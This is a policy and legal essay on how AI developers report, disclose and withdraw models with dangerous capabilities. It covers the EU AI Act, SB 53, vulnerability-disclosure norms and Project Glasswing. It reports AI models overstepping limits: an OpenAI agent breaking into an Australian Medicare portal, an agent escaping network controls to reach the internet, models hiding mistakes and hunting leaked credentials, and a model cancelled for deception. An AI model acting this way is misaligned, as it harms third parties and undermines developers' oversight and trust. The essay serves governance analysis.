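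This duty depends on how serious the capability is. If the model had only become better at finding flaws that free software already finds, the developer could conclude that its old reasons still held. The Act also requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model first meets the test for "high-impact capabilities", which means being as advanced as the best models available. The developer wouldn't have to notify the Commission again each time someone discovered another dangerous skill in a model that was already classified.

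The EU hasn't postponed these rules, although developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to delay most of the rules for high-risk systems, meaning AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The start date for those rules moves from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

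### OpenAI's break-in at an Australian agency

In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website, and the public didn't find out until September. OpenAI was still testing the model internally and had not yet released it, but the incident is a useful test of the reporting laws because OpenAI had confirmed the intrusion and knew the victim before it told anyone.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. Early on June 19 in Australia (June 18 in the United States), an OpenAI agent without the company's usual safeguards for public models was researching medical spending. After failing to obtain non-public data from a health statistics institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance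 program, and retrieved public and non-public data.

OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records, personal information or passwords. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models reached four Australian government systems that month, but the Medicare portal is the best documented.

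OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by August 12. The team found it while searching old training and evaluation runs, after a more serious incident in July when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 10, 29 days after the internal record, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address for cybersecurity tips from the public.

Agency staff read the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. According to Information Age, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny adds that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman didn't mention the breach. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government made the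 breach public on September 24.

OpenAI apologized four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It admitted that its models had accessed government websites in ways "they were not authorised to" and that it should have handled its response better. It had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

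On the public facts, OpenAI probably had no duty to report the breach under SB 53. Nobody was injured, and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. The deception category requires a model to deceive its own developer, but the published accounts describe an intrusion into someone else's system. If OpenAI's records did show such deception, the company would have had 15 days to report the incident after discovering it, which would be August 27 if counted from August 12. The public can't check whether OpenAI reported anything to California, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

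The position under EU rules is less clear. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, and the intrusion could arguably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day deadline. But the breach happened in Australia and involved an internal model, and Delaney and colleagues note that the AI Act doesn't specify whether its duties for models with systemic risk cover a developer's internal use. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, though Information Age reports that the government wants to introduce one in 2027. It is therefore unclear from the public record whether any AI-specific duty applied, but the case that one did is weak.

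OpenAI disclosed other incidents that month. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid their mistakes, searched for leaked credentials and uploaded files to public websites. The earliest incident dated from the previous October, and none of the dates given is in June. On September 25, the company said that its agents had interacted with several American government websites in unexpected ways (Global News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026). By September 30, it had notified 100 outside organizations about its models' misbehavior (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

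The company presented these disclosures as voluntary. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that there was "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards". OpenAI aims to publish incidents within six business days if they need no further investigation and within 12 if they need a little. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer. The Australian breach would probably have been one of these slower cases, although its victim had the most urgent need to know.

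### Who can order a model changed or withdrawn

The European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and run its own tests on the model, including through the developer's interface. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These measures are worded as requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply.

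The Commission can act before an incident occurs. In the hypothetical case, it could evaluate the model with the tester's tools and act on the result. Before demanding changes, it may open a structured dialogue with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. A withdrawal order could shut off the hosted version and the official download page, but not copies already downloaded.

National authorities have separate powers over AI systems, the finished applications that companies build with a model. Under Article 79, an authority with enough reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it in no more than 15 working days. If the operator fails to act, the authority can impose restrictions itself. Article 82 lets authorities act against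 a high-risk system that follows the rules but is still dangerous.

Article 26(5) requires businesses and public bodies that use high-risk systems to monitor them. If they have reason to think that using a system as instructed could create such a danger, they must inform its supplier and the authorities and stop using it. If a hospital used a triage system built on the hypothetical model and learned that the system could be turned against the hospital's own network, it might have to suspend the system even if the model's developer had done nothing. Because of the postponement, the duty to suspend doesn't apply until December 2027, and authorities have fewer rules to enforce under Article 79 until then.

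American officials have no comparable power over AI models. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the Attorney General can sue for penalties, but neither can order a developer to correct or withdraw a model. Perez (2026) finds in *The Law of Stop* that state AI laws generally require reporting, assessment or disclosure without giving anyone the authority to halt a system. Congress hasn't created that authority either. Perez counts binding requirements about stopping AI in only seven of 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam.

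The federal government has no power designed for this purpose, so it has used others. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to that model and to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar capabilities. It restored access worldwide on July 1, after training a classifier to block the method.

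The episode shows that a discovery can lead to a withdrawal within days without any reported harm. But it is a poor guide to what the law requires, because the government never published the order or stated its legal basis. Export controls also concern who receives a technology, so an order limited to foreigners would have left a dangerous model available to every American if Anthropic had been able to tell which users were foreign.

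The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is relying on its older power to enforce consumer protection law. CBS News reported in October 2026, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency was investigating possible violations by the two companies. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The investigation is not a finding that either company broke the law.

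The FTC's power comes from section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, even if the company didn't intend to. If the developer in the hypothetical case keeps reassuring customers with its old test results after day 10, the FTC could argue that it is deceiving them, even if no attack has occurred. Withdrawing the claim would remove much of the deception problem, but the model would still have the capability.

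An unfairness claim is harder to make. The FTC would have to show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Security teams' use of the same skill would count in the developer's favor. If the FTC won, it could order the developer to change its practices, but it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5.

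California Attorney General Rob Bonta is also investigating OpenAI. He opened an inquiry in September after the Hugging Face attack, and Duball reported in early October that he had subpoenaed the company for more information about its models' security and risks. The inquiry could produce facts about what OpenAI knew that aren't in the public record. Around the same time, OpenAI and other companies agreed to more internal oversight and independent audits under a nonbinding White House framework.

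Three federal proposals would give officials clearer powers, though none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, which Transformer published in December 2026, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, and the MONITOR Act's main requirement is government approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability would fit the Australian break-in much better than the hypothetical case, where the most likely attacker is a person using the model as intended.

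## What vulnerability disclosure norms offer for dangerous capabilities

Most AI incident laws require developers to report harm to a public body after it happens. The software industry has an older practice, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, that deals with dangers earlier. Someone who finds a security flaw reports it privately to whoever can fix it, then publishes the details once there is a fix or a deadline passes. The practice began as a professional norm and mostly remains one, but it can matter in court because American judges treat an industry's customs as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what reasonable care requires.

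### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers that a company's file-sharing program lets strangers read private files. Disclosure usually goes through five steps:

1. **Private report.** The researcher sends the company a description of the flaw and instructions for reproducing it. A researcher who wants help can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that contacts companies on researchers' behalf.
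2. **Acknowledgment.** The company confirms that it has the report, and the two sides tell each other what timing they expect.
3. **Reproduction.** The company's engineers check whether the report is accurate and which versions have the flaw.
4. **Fix.** The company writes and tests a patch. A coordinator may help, and may also alert other companies that build the same code into their products.
5. **Publication.** The company releases the patch, and the researcher or coordinator publishes the details so that users know why they should install it.

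A company can stall at any of these steps. Researchers respond by setting a publication date in advance.

### What a deadline does to a slow company

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists, to balance the public's need to know about a flaw against the company's need for time to respond. CERT/CC may wait longer in unusual cases, such as when fixing the flaw requires changing a technical standard. It may publish sooner if, for example, there is evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, or if the company doesn't respond or denies that the flaw exists. When CERT/CC introduced the 45-day rule, Government Technology reported that the center would continue to withhold exploits, the working code that shows how to carry out an attack.

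Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in software made by Google and other companies, gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the company releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days to publish so that users can install it. A company that commits to releasing a fix within two weeks after the deadline can get up to 14 extra days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the company gets only seven days.

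Google's researchers had spent more than a decade letting companies choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. A patch costs the company money immediately, while delay mostly endangers its customers, who can't complain about a flaw they haven't heard of. With a fixed date, a slow company has to explain an unpatched flaw to those customers. It can't avoid this by refusing to write a patch, because Project Zero then publishes the details along with its own assessment of the refusal.

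By July 2025, companies had met Project Zero's deadlines for fixing flaws in 95.5% of cases. One company responded 40% faster than before, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These figures are Project Zero's own and have no comparison group. Project Zero acknowledges that some companies handle its reports ahead of those from researchers who set no deadline, so part of the improvement may come from delaying those other reports.

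One objection is that publishing an unfixed flaw endangers users. Project Zero replies that it rarely has to publish one, and that it has released only 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch. A typical report also describes only one part of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another way in.

In July 2025 the team began a trial of earlier notice. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would announce which company had received the report, which product was affected and when the 90 days would end, but would still withhold the technical details (Willis, 2025). The trial addressed a delay that the original deadline did not cover. A chip supplier may fix its driver software promptly, but phone owners remain exposed until the phone's manufacturer passes the fix on. With early notice, the manufacturer knows to expect a fix.

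### The part that the EU has made compulsory

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected devices sold there, turned part of this norm into law on September 11, 2026. Article 14, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents affecting their products' security, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into updates.

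| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware | 72 hours after it becomes aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available | One month after the fuller notification |

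The manufacturer sends the reports through a shared platform to a national computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also warn the users at risk and tell them how to protect themselves. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine for breaking the reporting rules at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

The deadlines depend on what the manufacturer knows. In guidance published in July 2026, the European Commission treats a manufacturer as aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day (2026) notes that regulators are expected to look to it. A customer's complaint or a news story can start the process. But the reporting rules don't require a manufacturer to search its old products for exploited flaws, so a manufacturer that doesn't search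 may have nothing to report.

Under the disclosure norm, researchers start the process when they discover a flaw, but the Act's duty to report a flaw begins only when somebody exploits it. The Act's recitals exclude flaws found through good-faith testing from this duty. From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy for such flaws.

In the hypothetical case, the tester's report would not trigger Article 14. Nobody has exploited anything, and a model's skill at attacking other software is not the kind of flaw in the model that the Act describes. The Act also excludes software that customers use only remotely, unless it supports the functions of a covered product, so many hosted models would fall outside it. If an attacker used the model to break into a commercial program, the program's manufacturer would have to report the exploited flaw, but the model's developer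 probably would not.

The developer could still report voluntarily. Article 15 (official text on EUR-Lex) allows anyone to notify the authorities of "cyber threats that could affect the risk profile" of a product. A model that has become good at breaking into a certain kind of product arguably fits that description. The authorities must keep the information confidential, and notifying them doesn't increase the developer's liability, though what the developer did after learning of the danger could still create liability.

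### Two proposals for AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a similar system for flaws in general-purpose AI. Outside testers would follow agreed rules and report flaws on a standard form, recording which version they tested, what happened and how to reproduce it. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to every company that needs it, because a trick that gets around one model's refusals often works on others.

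This would give the hypothetical tester somewhere to send the result, and a form with a field for the version would prevent some of the disputes described earlier. But the scheme is mainly for things that have gone wrong with a system, and a model that finds security holes when a customer asks it to may be working as intended. The developer could reply that the tester had not reported a flaw, unless its program explicitly covered capabilities.

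O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, designed their process for capabilities. They call a capability dual-use if it seriously threatens security or public safety but may also help defenders. The person or organization that finds one would report it to the model's developer and to a central clearinghouse, ideally inside the US government. The clearinghouse would sort the reports, pass the important ones to an agency responsible for that kind of danger and form a working group for the most serious. Warnings would go privately to people who could use them:

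| Who receives the warning | What they could do |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | Check whether critical infrastructure needs stronger protection, or order tests of similar models |
| AI developers | Restrict the model, guard its weights against theft, or use it to find flaws for others to fix |
| Companies that supply computing power | Refuse to host the model, or shut down a system that is spreading like a computer worm |
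| Other businesses | Patch vulnerable software or, for a biological danger, improve the screening of DNA orders |

The proposal drew on interviews with 66 experts, many of whom complained that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. A vague definition can lead companies to report too much because they fear liability for staying silent, or too little because they aren't sure the law would protect them if they reported. O'Brien and colleagues leave open how to measure danger and where to set the threshold, so their process would not settle whether the hypothetical tester's result deserved a warning.

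Nobody has fully adopted either proposal. A 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report test results to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress has not created the clearinghouse. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The agreement could warn other developers, but it doesn't reach the hospitals, power companies and software maintainers that might have to prepare. The state laws described earlier don't require that warning either, because their reporting duties concern incidents.

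### How a capability differs from a software flaw

An AI developer can receive a report, acknowledge it and reproduce the result much as a software company would. The analogy is harder to apply to the fix. A patch closes a security hole and usually leaves the rest of the program working. A developer may be unable to remove a capability so cleanly, because it can survive refusal training and defenders also want it. If the capability is finding software flaws, the flaws that need patching are in thousands of other organizations' programs, so when a 90-day deadline ends, no single company has either fixed the problem or failed to.

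Publication is also riskier. Project Zero can argue that its reports are of little use to unskilled attackers, but a capable model may supply the missing skill. If the tester published the tool setup, anyone with a copy of the weights could use it the same day. Even an announcement without technical details could do harm, because attackers who heard that a particular downloadable model can break into servers would know which model to try. They learn very little from hearing that Project Zero has found another flaw, since everyone assumes that complicated software has flaws.

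According to O'Brien and colleagues, defenders have time to prepare if attackers either don't yet know about the capability or know about it but have no access to a model that has it. Because the hypothetical developer has already released the weights, defenders have this time only as long as the capability stays secret.

Secrecy about a dangerous capability is hard to maintain because so many people may need to prepare for it. Project Zero normally tells only the company or project that can write the patch, because it has seen sharing reports with other affected organizations lead to leaks and slower fixes. A dangerous capability may threaten organizations that have never dealt with the developer and don't know they are at risk. A clearinghouse could choose which of them to tell, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

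Rival developers may also have the same capability already, or be close to building it. The software industry has some experience of shared problems such as Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws in processors from several manufacturers, which Project Zero waited 216 days to disclose. Those manufacturers already had products to fix and a shared interest in keeping quiet until they had fixed them. A rival AI developer, however, might respond to a warning by testing its own model, or by trying to reproduce an ability that customers would pay for. No agreement among American companies could stop a developer elsewhere from releasing a similar model a few months later.

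The best reply to these objections is that early warning can be useful even if nobody can remove the capability and it is certain to spread. Defenders can use a model to find security holes and close them before attackers have anything comparable. How much a warning helps depends on whether defenders can act faster than the capability spreads. It helps most with software, where a good patch can take days, and less with biological threats, because a new vaccine or a better way of screening DNA orders takes much longer.

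### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a large, well-documented attempt to give defenders such a head start. In April 2026 the company gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software for vulnerabilities (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Willison quotes the launch announcement's warning that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Anthropic was in a much better position than the hypothetical developer because it had discovered the capability before making the model generally available and hadn't published the weights.

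The head start was short, because Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after Glasswing began. Provos and AISLE had also shown that publicly available models could do some of the same work, though often with human guidance.

Some partners made good use of the time. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. But outsiders can't measure most of what the partners fixed in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out. The public figures cover open-source software, which Anthropic searched itself. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

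| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Findings that maintainers received, some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers answered | 3,635 |
| Findings that maintainers patched | 629 |

The security firm VulnCheck drew a harsher conclusion from the ledger in which Anthropic tracks individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had received. That is a repair rate of about 4%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September, while Anthropic's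 total of possible vulnerabilities had grown by nearly 12,000.

The 4% figure is probably too low. Cornelißen compared the two sets of numbers and found that the ledger lists 217 of the 629 patched flaws as fixed. Counting all 629 gives a rate of about 12%. Many of the reports were also recent. VulnCheck had counted 2,096 unfixed reports in September, so at least 2,770 of the 4,866 were added after that and were probably still within the usual 90 days. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has some interest in casting doubt on a rival source, though its individual numbers match Anthropic's. Even at 12%, maintainers had not patched about seven of every eight flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

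Human labor is the main constraint both for those who report vulnerabilities and for those who receive the reports. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as short of people to check what its models find. Anthropic now also sends unchecked findings to maintainers who ask for them, which shifts the checking to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still awaiting a verdict.

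AI could eventually speed up the repairs as well, but a model that can find a flaw may not be able to patch it well. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated vulnerabilities under various conditions. The models rarely closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, and six difficult cases aren't representative of ordinary bugs. Still, maintainers have good reason to check AI-written patches carefully, which takes time.

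These figures also show a limit to what deadlines can achieve. The threat of publication works on a company that could fix a flaw but would rather spend the money elsewhere. It does little to speed up a volunteer with hundreds of reports to read. Anthropic follows the 90-day convention, but by its own count maintainers had not yet patched 4,458 of the flaws it had reported. Publishing all of those on schedule would release about 47 times as many unpatched flaws as Project Zero had published by July 2025. Project Zero's claim that such disclosures do little harm depends on their being rare. Some projects have already changed how they handle reports. Cornelißen notes that curl was receiving so many that since October 26 it has accepted those of low and medium severity only in public.

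It is harder to tell whether Glasswing has prevented attacks. VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and it treats this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But defenders may have patched the important flaws in time, or some attacks may have gone unnoticed.

The hypothetical developer should send warnings that people have the capacity to use. Once its engineers reproduce the result on day 10, it could run the model on a small number of widely used programs, confirm the worst flaws and send each maintainer a tested patch. Meanwhile, it could privately warn the companies that host its open weights and ask the tester to delay publishing the tool setup. Sending maintainers thousands of unchecked findings would create a record of disclosure, but it might bury the most dangerous flaws among false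 alarms while people with copies of the weights could be searching for the same flaws.

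## Restricting, withdrawing or replacing a released model

Warning the people who maintain vulnerable software does not make the model less capable. The developer also has many options for dealing with the model, from restricting it to replacing it with a safer version or taking it off the market. American courts rarely impose a duty to recall products, and few officials have the power to order an AI model withdrawn, so the developer usually decides what to do.

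### The range of corrections

*Deployment corrections*, by O'Brien and colleagues, sorts the options for a hosted model into five groups. It gives no timings, so the speeds below are rough estimates based on the work each change involves.

| Correction | What it stops | How fast it works | What it costs users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting users, by blocking abusers or admitting only approved customers | Misuse by people the developer can identify, unless they return under another account | Minutes to block an account, but days or weeks to vet customers | Almost nothing if only abusers lose access, but a lot for honest customers left off an approved list |
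| Limiting how often people can use the model | Large automated operations, but not a single dangerous answer | Minutes to hours | Slower work, and agents that stall partway through a task |
| Restricting features, for example by filtering answers, ending fine-tuning or limiting autonomy | Particular kinds of output or long unsupervised tasks | Hours for an existing setting, but days or weeks to train a new filter | Refusals of some legitimate requests, and broken applications if they rely on the feature |
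| Restricting uses, for example by banning high-stakes applications or cutting off web browsing and other tools | Harm that depends on where the model operates or what it can reach | Hours to disconnect a tool, but longer to enforce a ban | The loss of some products built on the model |
| Shutting the model down | All use through the developer's own servers | Seconds to hours once someone gives the order | The loss of everything that depends on the model |

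A developer can combine these measures, for instance by filtering attack code for most customers while letting approved security firms keep full access. Retraining a model to refuse dangerous requests also belongs in the third group, even though it leaves the capability in place.

### Preparing, monitoring, acting and recovering

O'Brien and colleagues adapt a four-step process from cybersecurity. In the preparation step, the developer decides which findings will trigger a correction and who can order one. It also agrees with important customers on what they will use if the model becomes unavailable, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The developer's contracts should allow sudden restrictions, because a promise of uninterrupted service could pressure it to restore a dangerous model.

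One of their hypothetical cases shows why security staff may need the authority to shut a model down themselves. A model starts hijacking other users' requests overnight, and an automatic rule cuts off most customers once more than 3% of answers are unsatisfactory. By 5 a.m. the security team has worked out that someone or something has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, but the company's plan allows the team's leader to shut the model down without anyone else's approval.

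Monitoring provides evidence for deciding whether to restrict, withdraw or replace a model. Staff repeat tests, watch for suspicious use and sort real dangers from false alarms. If the alarms are too sensitive, their recipients may start ignoring them.

When staff confirm a serious danger, they contain it, then try to fix the cause. Blocking one account may contain a single user's attack, but a fix might require retraining and weeks of tests. The developer should also alert the authorities and tell customers, starting with those whose services protect people's safety. The developer tests the repaired model, ideally with outside help, before restoring access. It then works out why it missed the problem and decides whether to compensate customers.

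In the hypothetical case, the engineers confirm the tester's result 20 days before they brief senior management. If the company had decided in advance that a confirmed result would trigger temporary limits, the engineers could have applied them on day 10.

### How much evidence is enough

Developers have added safeguards on fairly weak evidence of danger. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 with stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. It could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for previous models, that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It had not established that Opus 4 could do this. The company added classifiers to block a narrow range of weapons-related answers and tightened security around the model's weights.

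OpenAI took a similar approach that July when it launched ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and use other tools. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards it had designed for models with that ability. In December, Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI was assuming its new models could pose a "high" risk. OpenAI confirms in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it couldn't rule this out. It also treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

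OpenAI's Astra model shows how a developer's response can change as the evidence improves. On August 7, 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI determined that the model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking skill. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. After more tests, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the threshold and announced this in *Path to Astra* on September 1. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it in September with stronger safeguards.

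These three decisions were easier because Anthropic and OpenAI made them before the models were public, when no customer yet relied on the products. After release, the same evidence can justify a temporary, low-burden restriction without justifying a shutdown. Negligence law has a well-known formula for weighing such precautions. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L.

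Suppose a capability could cause $100 million in damage. A filter would prevent $80 million of it and cost users $1 million, while a shutdown would prevent all of it and cost them $30million. The filter is worthwhile if the probability of the damage is above 1.25%. Compared with doing nothing, the shutdown is worthwhile only above 30%. Once the filter is in place, a shutdown would prevent only another $20 million in damage at an extra cost of $29 million, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if the damage were certain. If attackers could easily get around the filter, however, the shutdown might be the better choice.

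Courts don't usually have figures this neat, and many wouldn't weigh deaths against customers' inconvenience this way. But the calculation explains why a developer can reasonably restrict a model before it is sure of the danger. It also weakens the common excuse that a shutdown would have been too great a burden. A developer that did nothing for a month can't rely on that alone if a filter would have been only a small burden.

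When a company takes a precaution because it can't rule out a danger, the precaution shows that the company was aware of a possible risk, but it is poor evidence that the company knew the danger was real. Treating it as an admission of actual knowledge would penalize more careful developers.

### What companies promise about released models

Safety frameworks are clearer about planned releases than about models already in use. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine set conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight set conditions for halting development. Nine also cover when or how often the company will test its models, and such tests can continue after release, but a commitment to keep testing does not establish what the company must do if a test goes badly.

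OpenAI's framework has this gap. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk without further safeguards. For models already in use, it describes monitoring to help decide whether more safeguards are necessary, and teams that investigate incidents and "take action to mitigate and contain" them. Its description of that response doesn't mention withdrawing the model. OpenAI's later *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, which is again a rule about development.

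In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic promised to withdraw a model that had crossed a capability threshold if the company couldn't adequately protect the model, and to replace it with one below the threshold. Anthropic has since replaced that version, so the promise shows what a framework can contain, but it may no longer bind the company.

Under SB 53, California's Attorney General could enforce a clear promise to withdraw a model much more easily than a promise to consider "appropriate" action.

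### What developers have withdrawn, paused and cancelled

Several well-known decisions to stop a model concerned products that the public couldn't yet use.

| Decision | Was the model public? | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rolls back a GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes | The rollback began three days after the release was complete and took about a day |
| Anthropic withdraws Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a government order, June 2026 | Fable 5 was public; Mythos 5 had restricted access | The order came three days after Fable 5's release, and access returned 19 days later |
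| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models, summer 2026 | No | Two weeks |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models, September 2026 | No, the pause concerned research and testing | September 20 to October 1, or 11 days |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No | OpenAI confirmed the decision on September 28, before a planned October release |

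An update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively flattering and too willing to endorse users' doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday the company had decided that the behavior was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had relied on favorable test results and feedback from a small group of users.

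This was a change in how the model tended to behave rather than the discovery of a dangerous capability, and it was unusually easy to reverse. OpenAI still had the old version, and customers had had only a few days to build on the new one. If a capability has been in a model since its original release, the developer may have no safe earlier version to restore.

OpenAI's September 2026 pause began after an agent meant to use only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the company's network controls and reached the live internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that training run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the wider decision to September 25, so the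 full 11-day pause may apply only to the first run. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) confirms that training resumed on October 1.

OpenAI can now carry out such a decision faster. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that the company can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Deciding to give the order will probably take much longer, as it did in September.

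OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of how it behaved. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI found high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had launched earlier that month, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*. OpenAI had released that model even though it met the company's Critical threshold for hacking skill, because the company thought its safeguards were good enough.

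In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compares releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison supports the decision to cancel, but a developer has a harder problem if people are already using the model. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of such choices. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the cause in place. The same warning applies to a developer that wants to restore a withdrawn model.

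None of the five decisions is a clear example of a developer withdrawing a public model on its own initiative because it discovered a dangerous capability. They show that developers can act quickly, but little about how much proof a developer would require before withdrawing a product that customers depend on.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can run them without any connection to the developer, copy them, remove the model's safeguards or train new models from them. Even if the developer persuades every official site to delete the files, anyone who kept a copy can upload it again.

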